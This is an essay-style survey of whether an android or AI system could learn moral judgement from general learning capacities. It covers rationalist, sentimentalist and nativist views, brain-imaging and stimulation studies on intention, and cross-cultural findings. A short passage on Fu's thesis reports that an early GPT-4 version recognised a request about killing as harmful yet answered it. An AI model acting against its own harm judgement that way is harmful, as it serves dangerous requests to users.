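# Whether artificial agents can learn moral competence from general cognitive capacities

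## What it would mean for a machine to learn right from wrong

Moral psychology studies how people judge acts to be right or wrong, and philosophers have argued for centuries about which part of the mind they use to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Sentimentalism* recounts how David Hume and Adam Smith asked whether reason, sentiment or a kind of intellectual intuition explains why people approve of some things and blame others. The answer affects whether artificial agents can learn to tell right from wrong. If this takes only general cognitive abilities, a machine that has them should be able to learn it. But a machine without feelings or inborn moral ideas should fail if either is required, or at best copy the verdicts of others.

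### May's android

In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain* (2023), the philosopher Joshua May writes that moral rationalists, who think moral judgement depends on reasoning and not on emotion, would expect an android to acquire moral judgement if it had general capacities for learning and lived among other social creatures. He mentions theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend), the calculation of outcomes, and the ability to sort kinds of act as keeping or breaking a general rule. May introduces these with the word "including", so the android might need other capacities too.

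Suppose the android watches a woman walk out of a café with somebody else's umbrella. It can use theory of mind to work out whether she thought the umbrella was hers, calculate outcomes to foresee that the owner will get wet, and classify what she did under a rule against taking other people's things. May calls these abilities domain-general because they serve many subjects, including morality. A poker player, an engineer and a customs clerk use them all day without making a moral judgement. The android still has to get from what it has found to the verdict that the woman did wrong, a step May attributes to learning.

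May adds that an android that could reason but had no behaviour, goals or desires would "probably" be incapable of full-fledged moral judgement, because moral judgement applies inference to decisions and actions, not only to abstract questions. May does not specify which goals would suffice, or whether they would have to include concern for other people. A chess program has a goal of sorts, but that seems unlikely to be enough.

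Rationalists should expect all this, but no one has run the experiment. May bases the expectation on evidence about human brains, which seem to handle moral questions with general-purpose cognitive capacities.

### Judgement, performance and competence

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or a state of affairs is morally right, wrong, permitted, good or bad, and it can be mistaken. A man from a feuding clan who sincerely believes that he ought to kill his cousin's killer is making a moral judgement, and May's rationalism takes no side on whether people's moral judgements are reliable. If the android grew up with the clan, it would presumably pick up the clan's verdicts, and the rationalists' prediction would still have come true.

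Anyone who wants the android to judge *well* is therefore asking for more than May predicts. Two terms used in a 2026 *Nature* paper by May and researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities help here. As the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) summarises them, moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs by any process, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

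UAB Reporter touches on the lie that protects a surprise party. Suppose a man tells his wife he has to work late when he is actually preparing her birthday party. Two AI systems are asked whether he has wronged her, and both answer no, so their performance is the same. The first answers no because "surprise party" nearly always appears with indulgent remarks about fibbing in its training text. The second answers no because the deception will last only a few hours and the wife will be glad of it once she learns the truth. If she hates surprise parties and once made him promise never to give her one, the first system still answers no, but the second changes its answer. If instead the party moves from a Monday to a Tuesday, neither answer should change, because the day of the week doesn't affect whether the lie is wrong.

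Real systems are unlikely to be purely one kind or the other, and it is also hard to tell from the outside which kind a system is.

The terms "competence" and "performance" have an older use that can mislead here. The linguist Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying capacity and "performance" for how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may garble a sentence. In that use, the usual worry is that performance makes competence look weaker than it is. With moral machines, the worry is mostly that performance makes it look stronger, but both can happen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) that cannot reply in the format a test demands, although the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability being tested. A single test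 result therefore proves little, whether the model passes or fails.

Others define moral competence differently from May. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call it the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This appears to require less, though they too object to evaluations that ignore reasoning and look only at verdicts. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines it much as May does, as the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much stronger sense, reserved for agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current language models are competent in that sense. May's definition falls in the middle because it requires the right considerations to produce the answer but doesn't require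 the system to care. Even by this standard, May told UAB Reporter in April 2026, current AI systems do not have moral competence, though future ones might.

### Reason, emotion and what is inborn

Rationalism, as May defends it, is the psychological thesis that moral judgement is at bottom a matter of inference, which means forming beliefs, or states much like beliefs, on the basis of others. Much of this inference happens without awareness, as when someone concludes from a stranger's manner that the stranger is honest. Rationalists can grant that emotions help people notice what matters morally, but they deny that moral judgement needs emotion in a way that judgements about mathematics or geography do not. The thesis does not include the further claim that people can know moral truths by pure thought, as they know truths of mathematics.

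Sentimentalists hold that moral judgement requires emotion. In *Is Morality Innate?*, Jesse Prinz argues that to have a moral attitude towards an act, a person must have a sentiment that disposes them to feel a self-blaming emotion such as guilt or shame when they do it, and an emotion such as anger or contempt when somebody else does. On this view, an android without emotions could report very well what people condemn, but it could make moral judgements only at second hand. May cites Prinz's comparison with a person blind from birth, who can judge that ripe bananas are yellow by relying on what sighted people have seen.

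Moral nativists think that people are born with specifically moral concepts or principles. In *Universal moral grammar*, John Mikhail (2007) models this idea on Chomsky's linguistics. He proposes that the mind contains a moral grammar, a set of rules and concepts that produces verdicts on new cases much as a speaker's grammar produces verdicts on new sentences. One of the main arguments for an inborn grammar is the "poverty of the stimulus". According to this argument, children's moral judgements draw finer distinctions than they could have learned from what they see and hear, so some of the structure must be inborn. If that is right, an android with general learning capacities and good company would still lack something that every child starts with.

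Accounts of moral judgement based on emotion systems, an innate moral grammar and rational learning differ on two separate questions. One is whether reason or emotion produces a moral judgement, and the other is whether the capacity for it is learned or inborn. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, presents the three roughly as competing answers, with the first two as the established accounts and rational learning as its own.

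Prinz, for instance, combines emotion with learning. He holds that morality rests on the moral emotions but is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, also give feeling the main role but treat it as partly inborn. They propose that people are born prepared to feel flashes of approval or disapproval at certain patterns of events involving suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity, and that cultures build their different moralities on top. Mikhail's grammar is also inborn, but it works by rules. The philosopher Shaun Nichols holds the remaining combination, learning by inference.

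Nichols (2021), in *Rational Rules*, argues that people acquire central parts of their moral systems through general-purpose statistical learning. The theory is empiricist because the learning procedures are not specific to morality, and it gives those parts of morality rational credentials because the procedures are forms of rational inference. A theory can be both empiricist and rationalist, since where ideas come from is a separate question from how people reason with them. May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) calls Nichols's empiricism "a form of rationalism", although that term has usually been associated with inborn ideas, above all in Descartes and Leibniz, and Cameron Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, still remarks that nativists tend to be rationalists. Nichols also thinks that emotions are essential to normal moral cognition in human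 beings, so his view is closer to May's on how people learn moral rules than on everything that goes into a moral judgement.

Empiricists can accept that the mind has some inborn structure. Buckner points out that a mind with none would learn no more from experience than a slab of stone would, and that practically every influential empiricist has known this. The dispute is over whether any of the inborn structure is specifically moral. Prinz gives the example of pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner conditioned to play toy pianos. No one needs to suppose that pigeons have a piano faculty, since they learned with a system they use for all sorts of things. May's android also starts with a good deal of equipment, and the proposal requires only that none of it be a moral faculty.

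### How a machine might learn

Deep learning means training neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The network processes an example, then the training program measures the error in its output and slightly adjusts the connections to reduce that error next time. Nobody has to write down the rule the network ends up following. May says that modern rationalists take this sort of learning as their model of moral thought, rather than a mathematician working through a proof.

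In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards or penalties, and comes to choose acts with a higher expected reward. A rat learns this way to keep out of the electrified corner of its cage. Developers use a version of this method on language models. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) explains that feedback from people shifts the model's probabilities towards the answers they want.

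Bayesian inference is a way of revising confidence in rival hypotheses as evidence comes in. One multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then compares the results. May's review illustrates this with dice, and two are enough to show the arithmetic. A friend secretly picks either a six-sided or a ten-sided die, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than a five. The six-sided die would do that with probability (5/6)¹², or about 11%, and the ten-sided die with probability (1/2)¹², or about 0.02%. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the six-sided die is now about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one. Nichols thinks that children use unconscious reasoning of this kind to work out how broadly a moral rule applies.

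These methods suggest a way to test the philosophical dispute. Buckner proposes building some agents with abstract knowledge programmed in by hand and others with only general capacities to learn from experience, then seeing which do better or behave more like people. May's review applies this idea to morality, saying that if AI systems do not learn moral rules under the same conditions as human children, that would be evidence against Nichols. The conditions matter because a language model trained on a large part of the internet has processed far more written moral commentary than any child has encountered. Its good answers are therefore weak evidence that an android could become morally competent with May's three capacities and some contact with others.

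### Consciousness and blame

Whether a machine can judge right from wrong, whether it is conscious, and whether anyone could fairly blame it are separate questions, but people easily confuse them. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, the more users see an AI system as acting on its own intentions, the more they hold it responsible, while those who credit it with feelings may want to protect it. Neither reaction depends on whether the system can tell a harmless fib from a betrayal.

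Rationalists can set consciousness aside fairly easily, since inference as May describes it need not be conscious even in people. May treats the moral status of AI systems, including whether they might one day have rights, as a separate question. Sentimentalists have more difficulty setting consciousness aside, because if a moral judgement requires guilt or anger, and these have to be felt, then a machine that feels nothing makes no moral judgements of its own. The capacity to feel would not be enough, though, since a mouse can suffer but makes no moral judgements. An agent can also make moral judgements without being open to blame. An eight-year-old in England, for example, may know perfectly well that stealing is wrong but is too young to be prosecuted for it.

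## The argument from human moral thinking to a learning machine

May gives the android only a few sentences and doesn't spell out why a rationalist should expect it to succeed. The reasoning seems to need four premises:

1. People make moral judgements with capacities that they also use outside morality.
2. Those capacities are forms of inference, and they are not moral emotions such as guilt or compassion.
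3. An artificial agent could have the same capacities.
4. An agent that uses them among other social creatures will come to make moral judgements.

If all four are true, an artificial agent in the right company could learn to make moral judgements.

May argues for the first two at length because they make up his case for rationalism about human beings. He only suggests the other two. For the third, he mentions that researchers already use deep learning to model human thought, including moral thought. He presents the fourth as something rationalists "would expect". His article is about the human brain, so he doesn't need to argue for the last two, but anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about machines does.

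### A network with no moral centre

May describes experiments by Jorge Moll and colleagues in which people in a brain scanner judged short statements right or wrong. Some were moral ("The elderly are useless"), some were not ("The elderly sleep more at night"), and some were scrambled words. The moral statements produced more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the amygdala, the temporoparietal junction and the cingulate. May finds it striking that studies of intentions and of moral dilemmas identified roughly the same regions using quite different methods.

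May's case depends on what else these regions do, because their extra activity for moral statements might, taken alone, suggest that they specialise in morality. He links the amygdala to learned values and rules for kinds of act, parts of the prefrontal cortex to working out consequences and combining them with general rules, the temporoparietal junction to reading intentions, and the cingulate to noticing conflicts and errors. People need all of this outside morality too. According to the review *The default mode network and social understanding of others*, other researchers had already found the moral network so spread out that they stopped looking for regions dedicated to morality and began asking what general-purpose processes contribute to it.

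EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, gives some idea of the order of events in moral judgement. In one study that May cites, people watched short videos of deliberate and accidental harm, and within 60 milliseconds they had used the temporoparietal junction to infer what the person in the video intended. In another study, which covered helpful as well as harmful acts, the amygdala appeared to send an evaluation to the prefrontal cortex a few hundred milliseconds later, at which point people made a moral judgement. In two further studies, participants judged an act immoral some milliseconds before they judged it disgusting.

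May takes the disgust studies as evidence that full moral emotions are commonly effects of moral judgement rather than causes of it. But these studies timed two judgements rather than the feeling of disgust, which can begin before a person judges an act disgusting. They also leave out guilt and anger, which are central to Prinz's theory. A sentimentalist might see support in the amygdala result, where an evaluation comes before the verdict. May answers that this evaluation is only affect, a positive or negative signal of significance that people need not feel, and that affect plays as large a part in recognising faces and understanding words.

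May also says that brain injuries don't tend to remove moral judgement alone. A stroke or head injury can remove a narrow piece of knowledge. A patient known as P.S., for example, had trouble naming fruits and vegetables but not animals. If moral judgement had its own circuit, one would expect some injuries to remove it and leave other abilities intact. Damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobe changes people's answers to moral dilemmas, but patients with this damage can also struggle to choose apples at the grocery store, so it affects more than moral judgement.

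One possible difficulty is that a stroke destroys tissue in one place. If a moral faculty were spread over the brain as widely as Moll's results suggest, no single injury would be likely to remove it and leave other abilities intact. The absence of such patients is therefore roughly what a believer in a scattered moral faculty would predict too. Finding one wouldn't prove that anything moral is inborn, either. Some stroke patients can no longer read but can still speak and write, and nobody is born with a faculty for reading, since writing is only about five thousand years old.

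### Shared regions and shared processes

Premise 1 is about capacities, but a brain scan shows where activity occurs. The smallest block of tissue that a typical scan can distinguish is a few millimetres across and contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two quite different processes can appear in the same place. A nativist such as Mikhail could accept every scan May cites and still hold that the moral grammar uses some of the neurons in these regions and mind-reading uses others.

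Direct comparisons between moral and other decisions give the premise limited support. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, pooled imaging experiments on moral, risky and ambiguous decisions. The researchers expected to find a broad circuit common to all three kinds of decision but found only three clusters of consistent activity. They link two of these, in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the right supramarginal gyrus, to a wide range of general functions, such as attention and cognitive control. The overlap is real, but reaching a moral verdict takes much more than paying attention.

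*Parcellation-Based Connectivity Model of the Judgement Core* (2023), which draws on 46 imaging studies, raises a different doubt. Moral and social judgement both engaged the default mode network, a set of regions that is active when people rest or think about themselves and others. Judgements of risk engaged the central executive network instead. So the capacities that moral judgement shares with other kinds of thinking may largely be capacities for thinking about people. The division isn't clean, because judgements the researchers classed as interpersonal followed the same pattern as risk. But if it is roughly right, the android needs abilities suited to social life as well as a general ability to learn. May's android already has theory of mind, so his proposal survives, but the android is rather less of a generalist than "domain-general" suggests.

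The meta-analysis *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* comes closer to May's own list of capacities. It associates moral dilemmas with evaluation and working out mental states, and other moral tasks more strongly with social cognition and communication. The researchers assigned these labels by functional decoding, which compares a pattern of brain activity with the patterns earlier studies found for known tasks. This method still infers mental processes from the location of brain activity, so it can't rule out Mikhail's reading.

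### Inference or mere computation

Whether the capacities count as inference depends on what inference includes. In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) distinguishes reasoning from visual processing. When a door swings open, its outline in a person's field of vision changes, but the door still looks rectangular. The visual system computes this from information the person has no real access to, and May doesn't call it reasoning. May does think a father who suddenly concludes that his son is on drugs has reasoned, even if the father can't say how, because he has moved from some beliefs to another.

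In *What Is Sentimentalism?* (2019), a commentary on May's book *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that May counts far too much as inference. On the common account that Kauppinen relies on, inference requires beliefs that serve as premises, a further state that serves as the conclusion, and some endorsement, possibly tacit, of the step between them. Someone who sees that an object is a piece of furniture need not do any of this. May had proposed that people infer it from a belief such as that the object resembles sofas, chairs and tables. Kauppinen replies that noticing the resemblance already requires the ability to recognise furniture. The two philosophers also disagree about the same sort of example, since Kauppinen thinks that a person can simply perceive that somebody is on drugs.

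Kauppinen says the same about sorting acts into right and wrong. People tend to judge causing harm worse than allowing it. May thinks they reason in accordance with a principle to that effect even if they don't believe it, much as they do with rules of logic they have never put into words. Kauppinen answers that judgements can match a principle without anyone having reasoned to them. The psychologist Joshua Rottman (2019) adds that a moral intuition without emotion isn't necessarily a product of reason, since it may have arisen passively, through evolved preparedness or growing up in a particular culture.

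In *Defending optimistic rationalism*, May (2019) responds by elaborating his conception of moral reasoning and argues that rationalism can capture insights that sentimentalists claim as their own. But in the 2023 article he concedes that the scientific evidence doesn't settle whether these automatic processes are inference or mere computation. He says his purposes require only that they are not associated with the standard moral emotions and could very well involve inference.

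This is a real gap for rationalism, because rationalists say that moral judgement *is* a matter of inference. It matters much less for the android. If a computation that falls short of inference produces moral judgement in people, engineers would not need to build inference into the android. The argument could work with a weaker second premise, that the capacities are not moral emotions. The stronger premise might matter for moral competence, though it isn't obvious that answering for the right reasons requires anything like a belief.

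Kauppinen also objects that the evidence for reasoning in moral judgement concerns reasoning about non-moral facts, such as what somebody intended or how far they were involved in the outcome. This objection is more damaging to the case for the android. Hume agreed that people often have to do a good deal of such reasoning before they can judge. Sentimentalists appeal to emotion to explain the next step, from the facts to the verdict that the act was wrong. Kauppinen gives an example: Clinton lied, lying is wrong, so Clinton did something wrong. Nobody denies that people can reason their way to that conclusion. The dispute is about how they come to believe that lying is wrong, and Kauppinen complains that May discusses reasoning *from* moral principles but not reasoning *to* them.

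May's 2018 paper offers rationalists two ways to respond. They can give up the idea that moral beliefs rest on foundations and say that people reason towards the most coherent set of moral beliefs, or they can accept that some moral beliefs are basic and deny that these need support from feeling. Both responses suit an adult who already has moral beliefs, but an android that starts with none still has to acquire its first.

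### From the adult to the beginner

Premise 3, that an artificial agent could have these capacities, looks easier to defend than it once did. Burr and Keeling wrote *Building machines that learn and think about morality* before large language models became common. They took up an argument by Brenden Lake and colleagues that AI systems lacked causal models of the world and an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology. Part of the evidence was that most people can play the video game Frostbite reasonably well after a few minutes, while deep learning systems needed hundreds of hours. AI has since advanced so much that few people would now base an objection to premise 3 on this argument.

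If affect runs through all human inference, as May's evidence suggests, an artificial agent with the same capacities would need something that serves the same function. The reward signals of reinforcement learning might do so, since affect in May's sense need not be felt. May thinks that a creature with unlimited time and resources could make moral judgements without emotions, but he doesn't say how well an android could make them with only seconds to decide.

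The fourth premise is the weakest. Adults in brain scan studies have already learned to make moral judgements, and learning a skill can require abilities that using it does not. A practised reader recognises most words at a glance, but a child who could never sound out letters would have trouble becoming a practised reader. May likewise grants in the 2018 paper that non-cognitive elements of the mind may be required for normal moral development and motivation, though not necessarily for mature moral judgement. This is a large concession because the android is a beginner. However, it covers only normal development, so a machine might still learn moral judgement in some other way.

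Burr and Keeling suggest that the android may lack the innate tendencies human beginners have to evaluate certain features of their surroundings, such as a tendency to see unfair situations as bad. On the view of moral reasoning they adopt, people build their moral concepts around these tendencies. Other primates also react badly to unfairness. An android without any such tendency could notice that one child got five sweets and another got none, but it would need some other reason to treat this as bad.

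Its neighbours might supply the reason, but sentimentalists can then ask where the neighbours got it. Kauppinen recalls Adam Smith's view that people make most moral judgements by general maxims reached by induction, but that the first perceptions of right and wrong can't come from reason. Kauppinen also describes a more modest view, that emotions explain why certain patterns of moral judgement spread through a society and last. On this view, emotions indirectly explain even the judgements of a person who never responds emotionally.

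If that is right, an android raised among human beings might learn to make moral judgements perfectly well, but a sentimentalist could still attribute this to the feelings of the people around it. A colony of androids that interacted only with one another would be a better test. May's phrase "other social creatures" seems to cover such a colony too, though he may not have had one in mind.

### Fu's argument from a machine to people

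Yuhan Fu (2023) also connects general learning with moral thought in machines in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield. While May reasons from human brains to an android, Fu reasons in the opposite direction, treating GPT-4, the language model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT at the time, as evidence about moral cognition in general. Fu argues that GPT-4 engages in moral cognition without an inborn moral faculty, and that a general learning system can therefore acquire moral norms.

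Fu takes the standard for moral cognition from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who divide moral cognition between two mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism picks up signs that a norm exists and works out its content. An execution mechanism stores norms, detects when one applies, and motivates the person to comply or to punish those who don't.

Fu then tried GPT-4 on several cases. GPT-4 recognised the classic trolley problem as a dilemma and brought up the relevant moral theories, though Fu admits this may be mere association. In the next case, which had the same form, a kindergarten teacher has one sweet and must choose between one child and five children in another room. GPT-4 advised the teacher on how to be fair to all of them. When Fu described committing plagiarism, GPT-4 called this dishonest and recommended retracting the paper and apologising.

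Fu also compares two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had documented. The early version identified a request about killing as harmful but answered it anyway, while the launch version, after further training, refused. Fu concludes that complete moral cognition requires human feedback as well as learning from text. One could equally say that the early version already made the moral judgement but did not act on it.

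A few good answers are evidence of moral performance rather than competence, and Fu's case for motivation is thin, since it rests on GPT-4 urging its *users* to comply with norms. May applied a stricter standard when he said in 2026 that current AI systems still lacked moral competence. Still, GPT-4 is evidence against the view that no system could learn moral norms without an inborn moral faculty, though it is much weaker evidence about how people learn them. A pocket calculator multiplies without having memorised a times table, but that doesn't show that children do the same. Fu accepts that GPT-4 learned very differently from a child, from an enormous quantity of text, and that it lacks human emotions and agency.

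Fu's version of the argument also doesn't need most of premise 2. The thesis treats moral cognition as an information-processing task, so it doesn't matter whether the processing amounts to inference. Fu agrees with Nichols that people can acquire moral norms through general learning, but denies that they do it as good Bayesians. Fu argues that people often respond to evidence against a moral belief as a threat to their self-image, and end up holding the belief more firmly. May could probably accept this, since he counts bad inference as inference.

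### Three readings of the conclusion

It is still unclear how strong a claim the android proposal makes about theory of mind, outcome evaluation and rule categorisation. One reading is that all three are *necessary* for moral judgement in any agent. The claim has to be about the whole range of moral judgement, because someone can judge that it is bad for an earthquake to kill thousands without considering anyone's intentions. A single agent that lacked one of the three capacities and could still make the full range of moral judgements would refute it. Neuroscience alone can't establish the claim, since even good brain scans show only which capacities people use, not which ones every possible agent must have.

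Another reading is that the three capacities are *jointly sufficient*, meaning that any agent that has them all and lives among social creatures will come to make moral judgements. An agent that had all three and plenty of social contact but never came to make moral judgements would refute this view. May doesn't seem to hold it, since his list is open-ended and he thinks the android would probably need goals as well.

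The reading closest to May's text is that the capacities are *sufficient given the right goals*. Shortly after introducing the android, he remarks that humans have goals and desires "like the android", so he evidently imagines it with some. An android that had the three capacities and the right goals but still made no moral judgements would refute this reading, but a defender could always reply that its goals must have been the wrong ones. To rule out that reply, somebody would have to list the right goals before the experiment. The list would also have to be in non-moral terms, because an android that already wants to do what is right has been given part of what it was supposed to learn.

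If the android's only goals are to stay in working order and to stay welcome in the group, it might learn which acts would get it thrown out and avoid them all without judging any of them wrong. In that case, those goals would not be enough for moral competence. If the engineers add concern for others and the android becomes morally competent, sentimentalists will ask whether that concern is an emotion.

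## Theory of mind and the judgement of intentions

A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy put it in the wrong bottle, and the patient dies. Another nurse gives the same drug in order to kill. An android that noticed only the nurses' actions and their outcomes would have no reason to judge them differently. To tell them apart, it would need theory of mind, the first capacity on May's list.

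### Grace and the white powder

In 2007 the psychologist Liane Young and her colleagues published an experiment that separates what a person believes from what her act brings about. Young (2011), in *How We Read People’s Moral Minds*, describes one of the stories. Grace and a co-worker are touring a chemical factory, and Grace stops to pour coffee. She spoons white powder from a nearby container into her co-worker's cup. Because the label on the container may be wrong, there are four versions:

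| | The powder is poison | The powder is sugar |
|---|---|---|
| **Grace thinks it is poison** | Intentional harm: the co-worker dies | Attempted harm: the co-worker is fine |
| **Grace thinks it is sugar** | Accidental harm: the co-worker dies | Neutral act: the co-worker is fine |

Most participants said that Grace did something seriously wrong when she tried to poison her co-worker and failed. They were much more lenient when she killed the co-worker by accident. So they gave more weight to what Grace believed than to whether the co-worker died.

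People still blame Grace more for the accident than for the neutral act, so the death seems to affect their judgement. Philosophers call this moral luck, because Grace's intention is equally innocent in both versions but the outcome is worse in one. However, her belief also differs, since it is false in the accident. Young and her colleagues therefore added a version in which Grace mistakes poison for sugar but the co-worker forgets to drink the coffee. Participants judged this Grace more like the one who killed by accident than like the one who served real sugar. They apparently thought she should have known better, which is reasonable in a chemical factory. To judge accidents as these participants did, an android would need to know what Grace believed and whether she had good grounds for believing it.

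### Scanning and disrupting the brain

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child watches Sally put a ball in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the ball to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will think it is when she comes back. Children under four generally say the box, because that is where the ball really is.

Neuroscientists have used tasks like this to look for brain regions that respond to beliefs. They compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs or maps, which also misrepresent the world but don't involve anyone's mind. The right temporoparietal junction, a patch of cortex above and behind the right ear, responds more to the stories about beliefs. When Young and her colleagues scanned people reading stories like Grace's, they varied whether the belief or the facts came first, and the region responded more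 strongly to the belief either way. People with a weak response tended to blame Grace more for the accident.

A correlation of this kind doesn't show that the region contributes to the verdict. Young and her colleagues therefore disrupted it with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic field to induce a weak current in the brain. In one experiment, published in 2010, participants received 25 minutes of stimulation and then judged two dozen stories. They came back ten days later for stimulation of a nearby control region. In the other experiment, new participants received half-second bursts as they judged each story, after they had read what the person in it believed.

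Stimulating the temporoparietal junction made people more lenient towards failed attempts to harm someone, such as when a man lets his girlfriend cross a bridge he knows is unsafe and she gets across safely. Stimulating the control region made no difference. Young says the stimulation also made people harsher about accidents, but MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* and May mention only the leniency. Participants still judged failed attempts to be worse than accidents. Rebecca Saxe, who led the research, told MIT News that the stimulation "doesn't completely reverse people's moral judgments, it just biases them".

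These experiments were tiny. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Soutschek and Mattes, lists eight participants in the first and twelve in the second. Its pooled results give a better estimate of the effect. Across 381 participants, stimulating the region changed moral judgements by about 0.35 of a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.57. The effect is modest, and the studies differed considerably in their stimulation methods and judgement tasks. One of them, *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, used stimulation intended to make the region more excitable instead of disrupting it. It reports that participants then blamed people less for accidental harm, while their other judgements stayed much the same.

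The meta-analysis also gives some support to May's view that the capacity is domain-general. Stimulating the region affected how well people could see a scene from someone else's position and how well they could stop themselves copying another person's movements, and neither task involves moral judgement. Soutschek and Mattes found no significant effect on empathy, which might support a rationalist view, but their estimate was based on only twelve results and was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one on moral judgement.

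### Knowing a belief and using it

Autistic people often have trouble working out what others think, though many autistic adults pass the standard tests of this ability. In *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*, Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) asked whether such adults would still judge some acts differently from other people. They first gave 13 autistic adults and 13 others a timed false-belief task and found no significant difference in speed or accuracy. The same autistic adults and a new comparison group of 15 then judged 24 stories, six for each of the four combinations of belief and outcome, on a scale from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The text stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember what the character believed.

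The autistic adults and the comparison group gave similar verdicts on intentional harm, attempted harm and neutral acts, but the autistic adults judged accidental harm less permissible. The comparison group clearly thought attempted harm worse than accidental harm. The autistic group didn't reliably distinguish the two, although with 13 people the study could easily have missed a real difference. The autistic adults' average IQ was 120, so a lack of general intelligence is not a plausible explanation for their judgements.

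Later findings are mostly similar. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* describes several studies in which autistic people judged accidents more harshly, and cites one exception. According to *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, researchers could distinguish intentional from accidental harm by the pattern of activity in the right temporoparietal junction in non-autistic adults, but not in autistic adults.

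Moran and colleagues conclude that the autistic adults gave too little weight to innocent intentions. They acknowledge that the task has no correct answers, so "too little" can only mean less than the comparison group gave. For example, someone who thinks that Grace should have been more careful with white powder in an unfamiliar factory may be right.

Typical children go through something similar. Most pass the false-belief task by four or five, but at four they still say that someone who accidentally misdirects a lost traveller while trying to help is naughtier than someone who tries to mislead him and fails. They become more willing to excuse accidents between about five and eleven. Moran and colleagues suggest that children may be able to represent a belief some years before they can weigh it against a bad outcome. The android may therefore need to do more than answer questions about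 Sally. It may also need to bring a person's belief to mind when judging what they did, and weigh that belief against the sight of a dead co-worker.

### Where intention counts for less

Nearly all of this evidence comes from industrialised societies. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, put similar questions to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or growers. The stories were about a man who hit someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he acted on purpose and in others by accident. Further versions didn't mention his intention but gave him a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. For example, the bag held either valuables or nothing worth taking.

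Across all ten societies, acting on purpose or with a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher verdict by about five. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the participants would have judged an accidental offence more harshly than some point on the scale, roughly 83% would have judged a deliberate one that harshly. The effect depended heavily on the offence, with intent multiplying the odds by about 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning the well, but by only 1.5 for the food taboo, which was not quite statistically significant. These figures combine intention with motive because the two had similar effects, so they don't measure the effect of intention alone.

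Intentions affected moral judgements most in the two Western samples, from Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa in Ukraine. The effect wasn't statistically significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. In some places people judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake to be nearly as bad as one who did it knowingly.

In a later paper, *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue against concluding that some peoples have a morality that ignores the mind. They point out that the effect of intent varied as much between offences as between societies. Every society also accepted some reasons for hitting a man, including self-defence and the need to reach a fire. In parts of Madagascar, people think intention is irrelevant to incest because they believe it brings failed crops and dead children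 whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same people distinguish sharply between a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident and one who breaks it on purpose.

The Yasawa islanders seem able to think about intentions, although their society discourages speculation about other people's reasons. In another experiment that Barrett and Saxe describe, researchers prompted participants to focus on a character's thoughts, and this changed the islanders' judgements more than those of Indo-Fijians or North Americans. The islanders could evidently use such information when prompted to consider it. An android that grew up on Yasawa might therefore need much the same theory of mind as one that grew up in Los Angeles, but learn to rely on it in different cases.

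### Judging without reading minds

The evidence so far suggests that people commonly use theory of mind in moral judgement, but not that they always have to. *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties* describes a model in which two processes contribute to a moral evaluation, one for identifying who caused the harm and one for inferring what that person intended. Only the second process needs theory of mind.

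*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* describes an experiment in which Marine Buon and colleagues tried to separate these processes. Adults judged a person who hurt someone by accident, a person who hurt someone deliberately, and a person who was merely present when the victim got hurt. Some participants judged normally, while others also had to repeat a stream of speech aloud, which takes up much of the attention needed for complicated thinking. The undistracted participants considered both cause and intention but gave more weight to intention. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) summarises research of this kind as showing that adults under mental load judge more like children, relying more on outcomes and less on intentions.

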